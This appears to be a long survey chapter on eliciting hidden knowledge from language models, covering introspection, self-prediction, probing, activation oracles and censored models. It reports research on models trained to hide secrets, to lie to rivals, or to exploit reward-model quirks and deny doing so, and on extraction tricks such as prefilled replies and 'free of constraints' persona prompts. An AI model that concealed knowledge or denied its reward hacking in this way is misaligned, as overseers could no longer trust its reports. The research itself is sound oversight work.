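The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though this could be true, since it often rains without a person knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, but this speaker goes on to deny believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this paradox to test whether language models understand how assertion and belief are connected.

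Researchers gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", built from 200 simple statements, and asked whether an imaginary speaker, Robin, made sense. Models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't asserting it, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points when the models answered without reasoning and by 53 when they used reasoning. For ordinary sentences, the same setting raised acceptance by only 15 points without reasoning and 6 with it.

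The models therefore recognise the paradox and know when it goes away. To find out whether they get there by reasoning about the speaker, Zheng and colleagues asked them two sets of questions. For each of 12 situations, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Then, for each sentence, it rated how likely it was that Robin was in each situation. If the model's view as a listener follows from its view of speakers, then

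P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

In particular, it should rule out any situation in which it thinks Robin would never say the sentence.

Many models violated this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. For example, she might have read the safety reports on a glass skywalk and still expect it to break. Most models answered that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, and would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when they were given that sentence, they answered that she might have said it.

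Reasoning made these models less consistent. With reasoning, they accepted as listeners 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without it. Their reasoning traces suggest a cause, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a remembered rule about such sentences instead of working out what a speaker would do.

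The mismatch may not be pure confusion, since a listener can reasonably allow for speakers who follow different norms, such as asserting whatever the evidence supports. The experiment is also about Robin's beliefs rather than the models' own. Even so, it shows that a model can give the right answer by applying a rule it remembers, without a consistent view of the situation. Similarly, a model that has read about Pearl's three steps might solve familiar counterfactual puzzles correctly but contradict itself on questions the textbooks don't cover.

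### Telling the explanations apart

Any behaviour fits some set of beliefs if the beliefs are bizarre enough. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, therefore argues that talk of belief is useful only when measured against a standard, such as what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. A tester can always explain a wrong counterfactual answer by inventing a false belief, but the explanation is useful only if it also predicts answers she has not yet seen.

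The four explanations make different predictions about what happens when a tester follows up a wrong answer.

| Follow-up | No belief | False causal belief | Belief that depends on context | True belief, badly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Answers scatter | The same error recurs | Answers change if the wording suggests a new context | Clearer wording helps |
| Set tasks that depend on the belief | No pattern | Actions fit the false belief | Actions fit the belief that the context brings out | Actions fit the true belief |
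| State the correct causal rule | The error disappears | The error disappears if the model accepts the rule | The error disappears if the rule overrides the context | The error persists |
| Ask for one step at a time | Little change | Little change | Depends on how the steps are worded | The error shrinks |

These predictions are rough. For example, a model may disregard a stated rule because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, as Yamin and colleagues found with false premises. That would look much like a failure to apply the rule.

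In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o was right about the links in the party puzzle but wrong about the whole chain, so it probably had the information and used it badly. The errors in He's policy study were stable, which is evidence against random guessing, but they could come from either a false belief or a consistent misreading of the question.

It is harder to tell whether a belief depends on context, because a longer context may also change how difficult the question is. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues avoid this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. A model can't get such a question wrong, so if its choice changes as the context grows, its belief has probably changed too.

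A tester can check whether a model reports its beliefs accurately by comparing its explanations with its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles that differ in several graded attributes, then ask which attribute mattered most. Over many choices, the tester can see whether the stated reasons fit the pattern. If the choices are systematic but the stated reasons don't match them, the model has a stable basis for its decisions and describes it wrongly. If the choices show no pattern, the model may have no stable basis to describe. The same comparison would work for causal beliefs, for instance by having a model choose treatments and then asking it what each treatment does.

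Researchers could check whether any of these tests can be trusted by implanting a false belief in a model. They could train one model on documents that state a false causal rule, tell a second to pretend the rule is true, and leave a third untouched. They would then ask all three the same counterfactual questions and run the follow-ups without knowing which model was which. A test that couldn't identify the model with the false belief would be a poor basis for diagnosing one in an ordinary model, whose beliefs nobody knows.

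## Asking models what they themselves would do

Counterfactual questions about a model itself may matter more for elicitation than those about the world, and they are easier to check. The vault's owner could ask the AI whether it would still have reported the diamond safe if she had given it only the weight sensor's readings and not the camera footage. If it correctly answers no, she learns that its report depended on the footage, which a thief can fake. She can check the answer by rerunning the AI without the footage.

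The basic test is to ask the model how it would answer a changed input, then supply that input in a fresh conversation and compare its answer with the prediction. A fresh conversation is needed because, if the prediction is still in context, the model may repeat it.

A model could pass in two ways. It may have introspective access (also called privileged access), meaning it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Or it may guess from what it knows about how language models usually behave. In that case another model could guess equally well, and the owner learns nothing she couldn't have learned from a different system she trusts more.

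### Finding the edge of a decision

In one version of the test, the model edits an input to try to flip its own decision. Researchers call the edited input a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is valid if the model's decision flips, and minimal if no smaller edit would have flipped it.

Suppose we ask a model whether a house with 4,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs more than $1.5 million, and its answer is no. At 5,000 square feet, its answer would be yes. The distance in the table is the change in each feature as a share of its range, averaged over the four features.

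| Edited house | Does the decision flip? | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 square feet, otherwise the same | no | 0.01 |
| 5,000 square feet, otherwise the same | yes | 0.03 |
| 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors | yes | 0.62 |

Only the second edit shows where the model's decision boundary is. The third is valid, but someone who knew nothing about the model could have proposed it.

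*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* used this housing task and two others, all with few enough features that the experimenters could record each model's decision on every possible input. When they asked for any edit that would flip the decision, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But its edits to the houses overshot the nearest valid one by 0.42 on average, and when it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. When the experimenters asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models often made edits too small to flip the decision. On a task about predicting people's incomes, the average share of valid edits across seven models fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

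The experimenters checked some possible explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions were stable, since 91% of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for the best models either, since o3 picked the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. In 30 randomly chosen cases, DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning contained no attempt to predict its own behaviour and often described the decisions as another model's. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised its share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%.

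All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a criterion: whether the edit changes the words that human annotators marked as decisive. An explanation could do well on that criterion by resembling human reasoning, without describing what led to the model's output.

### Self-prediction against prediction by another model

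The standard way to test whether a model has access to its own workings or is only guessing comes from *Looking Inward*. Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and kind of examples for both. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does on new tasks, it may be using information that isn't in the examples.

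The models had to answer questions about simple properties of a short response, such as whether a number was even, without writing out their reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 33% to 49%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

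Binder and his co-authors suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might first compute "Fuji" internally and then read off the "u". This would explain why models failed to predict properties of their long responses, such as the main character's name in a story, since a model can't compute a long response in one step. It would also explain the result of a second experiment, in which the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Where GPT-4o's answers changed, it predicted the new ones 35% of the time and the old ones 22%, although nobody had trained it on predictions of the new ones.

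The advantage disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Access or resemblance

A model may predict its own outputs well just because it resembles itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting its own outputs without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research which found that models are better at predicting similar models, and have no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity explains.

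For elicitation, a model's similarity to another may be nearly as useful as introspective access. A developer who distrusts a model could question a closely related one, which might be less likely to mislead her about the first. But the related model might also share whatever made the first untrustworthy.

Stricter definitions have made introspection harder to establish. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The models tested were no better at judging their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, than at judging other models'.

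*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. In one example, a model knows that Paris is the capital of France but reads in its prompt that Rome is. Researchers measured from the model's activations which claim dominated, then had the model predict the result. Singh et al. trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from only the words "France" and "Rome", as represented before the model processes them. The classifier was at least as accurate as the model, scoring 57% against 48% in one comparison. So the model could have predicted the result this well without consulting its internal state.

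There is evidence that models can detect when an experimenter has inserted a concept into their activations. But four open-weight models often reported an inserted concept when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards it. When a concept had been inserted, they may have noticed that something was unusual without knowing that anyone had altered their activations.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' forecasts of how often they would show certain behaviours with how often they did. Even when models were given the exact test questions, the correlation was only 0.24. When they were given a record of their own past behaviour instead, it was 0.19. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record, so the useful information was in the record, and models had no advantage in interpreting their own.

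### Training models to explain themselves

Training can greatly improve self-prediction. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answers changed without the hint. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same data to predict these changes. They did the same for the effects of activation patching on Qwen3-8B's output.

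| What the model had to predict | Model predicted | By itself | By another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of a short response (*Looking Inward*) | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether a hint or challenge sways it (*Looking Inward*) | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Its answer without a hint (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Its output after activation patching (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

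Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9% on the hint task and 5.0% on the patching task. Its answer on the hint task was nearly always that the hint made no difference.

Results on another task suggest that resemblance between models explains part of the advantage. Models had to describe what kind of text activates a given internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B. On a 100-point scale, a judge gave 76 to Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions, 77 to those of its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, and 70 to those of Qwen3-8B.

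Training a model to explain itself also changes it, so the explanations in its training data may no longer be accurate. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answered A with a hint and B without it, but answers B either way after training. The explanation in its training data, that removing the hint changes the answer, would then be false.

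The researchers looked at cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations. The trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, but only when training also penalised changes in behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

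They also found that the changes to activations that affected the model's answers most tended to affect its explanations most, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is the best evidence so far for self-simulation, since it suggests that the model uses much of the same computation to answer and to explain its answer.

However, the hint tasks are narrow, and the advantage may not extend to more varied behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of prompt edits to realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The model's task is to say whether renaming the parameters would change its description.

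After training on such questions about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B also got better at reporting whether a hint had swayed it, though its training data contained no hints. Before training, it claimed that every user's stated opinion had swayed its judgement. Afterwards it claimed this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. But when Karvonen and his co-authors trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other from the same data, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and her co-authors had found a clear advantage for self-prediction in the same two models. Karvonen's group suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits from many examples before any inside information helps.

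Some information about a model's decision can be hard to infer from a single conversation, such as how much weight the model gives each attribute of its options. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) describes models that learned to use particular weights when making choices. The models could report these weights accurately, and training them to report weights improved their reports even on decisions for which they had not been taught the weights. But the models may be recalling a fact about their preferences that they stored during training, rather than observing the decision as they make it.

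### Explanations that help someone else

An explanation doesn't have to come from introspection to be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict them. A model might judge from a patient's profile whether he has heart disease, and explain why. Other models then predict its judgement of a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure of success is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

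gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because 30% of the errors are gone. The gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% in the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points in the other four families. A model's own explanations therefore seem to add something, but most of the gain remained when another family's model wrote them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, but found that success didn't transfer easily between models or tasks.

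Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved. Karvonen and colleagues got worse results on open-ended conversations, where ordinary models' explanations didn't help observers. Explanations from specially trained models were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled the strongest observers.

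None of these tests gave a model a reason to hide how it decides. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations that are accurate in these harmless cases would stay accurate if the model had a reason to conceal something.

### Computing the answer from outside

An experimenter can also work out what a model would have done without asking it. Rerunning the model on the changed input answers only a rung-two question, how the model tends to respond to that input, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The rung-three question is what the model would have said on this particular occasion, with the same random draws.

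To hold the luck fixed, researchers treat the choice of words as a structural causal model. At each step, the model gives every possible next token v (a word or part of one) a score λ_v. The sampler adds random noise U_v from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like but lopsided curve, and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax over v of (λ_v + U_v).

Each token is then sampled with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The experimenter can apply Pearl's three steps directly by inferring the noise from the tokens the model picked, changing the prompt or the model, and recomputing the tokens with that noise.

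Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.6 and would answer yes to a changed version with probability 0.4. If it said yes to the original, rerunning it on the changed version with new noise would give a yes 40% of the time. With the same noise, the chance of a yes is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, because any noise that produces a yes to the changed version also produces a yes to the original.

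The answer of two thirds depends on assuming Gumbel noise. Another sampler could give the same probabilities but never output yes to both versions with the same noise, and the answer would be zero. This is the same problem as with the two coin machines, except that someone who runs the model can look up how its sampler works.

Even with the right sampler, holding the noise fixed preserves the choice of tokens but may not preserve their meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Because the agent picked "2" in the woods, the inferred noise favours "2" in the jungle, so the method makes a cautious agent more likely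 to confront the lion.

They instead classify each action by its meaning and carry that meaning over. Suppose the agent, without any information about the bear, would pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Options 1 and 3 are cautious, and option 2 is to face the lion. The agent's caution with the bear might raise the probability of a cautious action from 0.5 to 0.8. The method divides this 0.8 between options 1 and 3 in their original proportions, which gives 0.48 and 0.32, and leaves 0.2 for option 2.

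In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to write biographies of women instead of men. With fixed noise, the most probable profession changed in 40% of the biographies, compared with 4% under their method. But they had chosen profession as the meaning to preserve, so the result mostly shows that the method works as designed. It can't show that the model "really" would have kept the profession, because that depends on which features of the original the experimenter chooses to hold fixed.

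These calculations require no counterfactual skill from the model, which only has to produce text, but the experimenter must be able to construct the changed situation. Karvonen and colleagues give an example where this is difficult, in which the experimenter wants to know whether a model behaved well because of an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. No simple edit to the prompt removes only that suspicion, so the experimenter may have to ask the model or examine its activations.

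### Self-prediction and counterfactuals about the world

None of these studies measured both self-prediction and skill at counterfactuals about the world in the same models, so they can't show whether models that are better at one are also better at the other.

There are reasons to expect a model's skill at counterfactuals about the world to differ from its skill at counterfactuals about itself. A model needs a causal account of a disease to say what would have happened to a patient, but it may only need to compute an answer, as it would for any other prompt, to say what it would have answered. And since the usual check is a fresh run, the question is often about an intervention, which is rung two of Pearl's causal ladder, so the model doesn't have to infer the chance factors that affected an earlier run.

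Indirect evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found no clear relationship between general ability and success at finding minimal edits. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among proprietary ones. GPT-5.2 answered 89% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly when it could reason first, yet 7.7% of its explanations misled every observer, a similar share to the far smaller Qwen3-32B's 7.4%.

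Qwen3-8B, a small model, is the most instructive case because several groups have used it. It answered only 18.5% of UniCo's questions about the necessity of a cause correctly. After training on its own behaviour, it correctly predicted what it would have answered without a hint 83% of the time. The scores can't be compared directly, because most UniCo questions require a number, while the hint task offers a few options. But the model learned to report what had swayed its own answers without first being taught to reason about how events in the world could have gone differently.

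## Whether hidden knowledge has been found without counterfactual skill

If eliciting hidden knowledge requires counterfactual skill, nobody should be able to elicit it from a model that lacks that skill. The cleanest tests use models that hold information the experimenters already know, so the experimenters can check what they recover. These tests usually show whether the recovery method required the model to reason about a hypothetical, but they rarely measure how well the model could have done so, and a decisive counterexample would need that measurement too.

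### Models that err when they see a name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when the name was "Bob". The wrong answers follow a rule. On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls "12 + 7 = 29" true and "12 + 7 = 19" false. The researchers made 96 of these models from 12 sets of questions and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

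They then trained probes on the models' activations in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUC for telling true items from false ones. The floor is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe for the right answers in Alice's prompts. The result is the share of the gap that the new probe closes:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

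The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

The models processed a question and the probe read their activations, so they didn't have to imagine anything. They were weak by current standards, and the first LLaMA model, from the same period, did no better than guessing on CLadder. But Mallen and colleagues didn't test counterfactual reasoning, and their main figures are averages over all the base models. Recovery improved with the capability of the base model, as the weakest version of the threshold claim predicts, but general ability would explain that equally well.

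One of the probing methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs almost no labeled answers. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. On Bob's hardest questions, CCS recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the data, including Bob's prompts. Consistency was a poor indicator of truth once the training data included prompts that the model answered incorrectly.

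### What a truth probe measures

When a model always answers truthfully, "is this true?" and "is this what the model will say?" have the same answer, so a probe trained only on such cases could have learned to predict either one. Mallen and colleagues saw both outcomes. On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers.

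*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. The prescribed answer matches the true bit for allies but is its opposite for rivals, so a probe trained on ally prompts that has an AUC of a for the truth on rival prompts has an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

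At the model's final layer, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed lie. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low AUC for the truth did not mean that the model had erased the bit or hidden it well.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input instead of something the model had computed. Still, a failed probe is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

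The remedy needs examples in which the model lies and the experimenter knows the truth, and the vault's owner has no such examples for thefts she can't detect. Probing a different layer may help her more. In the models where the final-layer probe gave reversed answers, probes trained only on ally prompts read the bit perfectly from some earlier layers.

Changing the probe can also make it seem that the model has changed when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave 14 instructions to Llama-3.1-8B without altering its weights. Probes retrained for each instruction had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival prompts, while the AUC of a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

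### Secrets that a model uses and denies

A model that uses a fact but won't disclose it more closely resembles the vault's AI. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* covers three kinds of secret. Two versions of Gemma 2 9B had the user's gender as their secret, others had a word they hinted at but never said, and Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions. The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that depended on the secret, the models did about as well as an ordinary model given the secret in its prompt.

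A smaller model then acted as auditor and guessed the secret from a transcript and the output of one extraction method. The two crudest methods worked best. In one, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. In the other, they had it write the user's next line instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor guessed the user's gender and the coded instructions correctly more than 90% of the time. A blind guess at gender is right half the time. The methods helped little with the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that word. Neither method involves asking the model what would have happened in other circumstances.

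Reading the activations also helped, but less so when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may be absent from its activations. Ordinary requests that made the model use the secret gave better readings. A counterfactual question could do the same if its answer depended on the hidden fact, but so could a request for health advice if the hidden fact was the user's gender.

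*Split Personality Training* gets a model to describe a more elaborate secret in words. The researchers used a Llama-3.3-70B model that others had trained to exploit fictional quirks in its reward system, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. They added extra weights, switched on only after the model had answered, that made it review its own answer as an "honest persona".

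The persona caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and cleared 95.3% of the others, an overall accuracy of 96%. Without the added weights, the model never admitted to exploiting a quirk, so its accuracy was 50%. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B that reviewed the same answers reached 72%. That model couldn't have known about the fictional quirks, so the persona was probably drawing on what its own model had learned about them. The 96% somewhat overstates the persona's accuracy, because the researchers tried two to four wordings of the request for each version and reported the best result.

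Some of those wordings had the model speak as though it were now free of its training constraints. That is a kind of supposition, but the model only had to adopt a role, not work out what it would have done if it had been trained differently. Other wordings had a user interrupt and announce an investigation.

### Questions put to the activations

A probe answers only the question for which someone trained it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer many different questions, in ordinary words, about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one from a copy of the model they want to study. They record an activation v from the studied model and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

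h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the studied model's instructions, classifies texts, and predicts the words just before or after the recorded passage. None of these examples comes from a model with a planted secret.

The oracle named the word 21% of the time on the secret-word models, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It scored 59% on the coded instructions, compared with 52%. The studied model only had to process a prompt, and the oracle answered the question, so neither had to reason about a hypothetical.

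Another test is less impressive than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. The oracles for three open-weight models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. But the open-weight models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so these facts were hardly latent, and asking worked far better than using the oracle.

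Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles also invent details and that many of their answers are too vague to be wrong. Oracles may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case they reveal nothing that a reader of the text couldn't have worked out. Better training data made the answers much less vague but improved capability only slightly.

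Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some protection against invented answers. In a secret-word test by Bauer and colleagues, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only words on which at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of those words were right, but they covered only 19.4% of the cases. A method that usually gives no answer but is rarely wrong might still be quite useful, though it doesn't protect against a mistake that the model makes every time.

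### Facts that no experimenter planted

Hidden knowledge can also come from a model's ordinary training, without an experimenter planting it, as did the factual knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. In one case, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

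| Way of scoring the candidates | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts and its most probable answer was "BMW", at 76%.

However, the probe can only rank the answers it is given, and "Volvo Buses" was on the list because the researchers added it. Across the three models, the usual way of answering was right on 21.2% of questions. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 of the model's own answers raised this to 23.7%, and it reached 32.0% when the researchers made sure the correct answer was on the list. A questioner who doesn't already know the answer therefore gets less than a quarter of the 10.8-point improvement.

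*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies knowledge that models hold back. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models occasionally answer correctly anyway, so they must have some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions, paired them with more than 1,500 facts, and counted how many of those facts appeared across ten answers to each question.

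Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts about censored subjects without any intervention, and 73% after training on general examples of honesty. None of those examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must have already had the facts. Including unrelated question-and-answer exchanges in the prompt also helped, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false answers.

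Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the concealment rather than by making the model more honest. Training on ordinary chat also increased truthful answers, and filling the prompt with random exchanges had much of the effect of filling it with truthful ones. This is evidence against the idea that hidden knowledge can be elicited only once a model develops a reasoning skill, because the obstacle here was a habit that fairly crude interference could weaken.

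The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another system's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model to confess was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

One successful method does involve a hypothetical, because the model had to produce what a different speaker would say. The researchers gave it a document contrasting the replies of a censored system and an unbiased one, and let it write the unbiased reply. But honesty training recovered more facts from the smaller model without a hypothetical, so imagining another speaker was helpful but not necessary.

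### Whether MechELK recovers what a model knows

The strongest claim to general success comes from Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, who report an average elicitation accuracy of 84.7% on three benchmarks, including one based on the models that err for Bob. Their method has three stages:

1. Attach the correct answer and several wrong ones to a question, and find the internal features that respond most differently to the correct one.
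2. Keep the features that make the model more likely to give the correct answer when amplified.
3. Amplify those features while the model answers the question.

All of this requires the experimenter to supply the correct answer. The method pushes the model towards that answer, and the reported accuracy is how often the push succeeds, so it can't show whether the model knew the answer beforehand. A tester could judge how meaningful the score is by supplying a wrong answer and checking whether the method "elicits" that too.

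Park and colleagues offer a proof that the features which survive the second stage show latent knowledge. Because amplifying these features initially makes the correct answer more probable, they conclude that enough amplification makes it the most probable answer. This doesn't follow, since the correct answer's probability might rise from 1% to 5% and then fall again while a wrong answer stays at 60%.

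The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives CCS an average of 78.5%, but the results in its main table average about 74% for CCS and 83% for MechELK. It describes a drop in false alarms from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%. The abstract states that the method finds latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive, but no result in the paper matches this number. Some of these errors make the method look worse than the data do, so they suggest carelessness more than exaggeration. The circular procedure is the more serious fault, and because of it MechELK provides no evidence for or against the threshold claim.

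### Acting as if for a better evaluator

In Evaluation-Conditioned Training, Harris and colleagues label each training example with its evaluator, then describe a better evaluator at test time. This method depends on a hypothetical more than any of the others, because the model has to extrapolate from evaluators it has encountered to one that may not exist.

In the arithmetic experiment, the label was a percentage indicating how easily a user could sway the evaluator. With a label of 0%, which never occurred in training, the model judged 73.8% of sums correctly, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels and 48.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. It accepted wrong sums more often when the test label was higher. The model could have done this without any idea of what an ideal evaluator is, by learning to reject more sums at lower percentages and extending that trend below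 50%, the lowest label in training.

The experiment with politically slanted articles required even less extrapolation, because the training labels ran from strongly progressive to strongly conservative and the new label, "unbiased", falls between them. The labels mattered, since shuffling them removed the whole benefit. But even-handedness is a way of writing, not a hidden fact, so this result bears only indirectly on latent knowledge.

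Neither experiment tested counterfactual reasoning, which is rung three of the causal hierarchy. A rung-three question would be what the model, having given a particular answer to a lenient evaluator, would have said to a strict one on that occasion. In both experiments the model only had to respond to a new description, a task that involves at most a question about an intervention.

Three of the nine training runs in the arithmetic experiment failed. All nine started from the same model, so a difference in counterfactual skill at the start can't explain why only some failed.

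### Which aims the experiments serve

Elicitation can aim to retrieve a fact, recover a world model, or get an honest answer that the questioner can't check. Most of these experiments recovered facts that the model had either failed to produce or deliberately withheld.

| Experiment | Closest aim | What the studied model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | a fact, with harder questions as a stand-in for uncheckable ones | process a question |
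| *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* | a withheld fact | continue a text |
| Karvonen and colleagues | a withheld fact | process a prompt |
| Gekhman and colleagues | a fact the model rarely or never states | process a question and a candidate answer |
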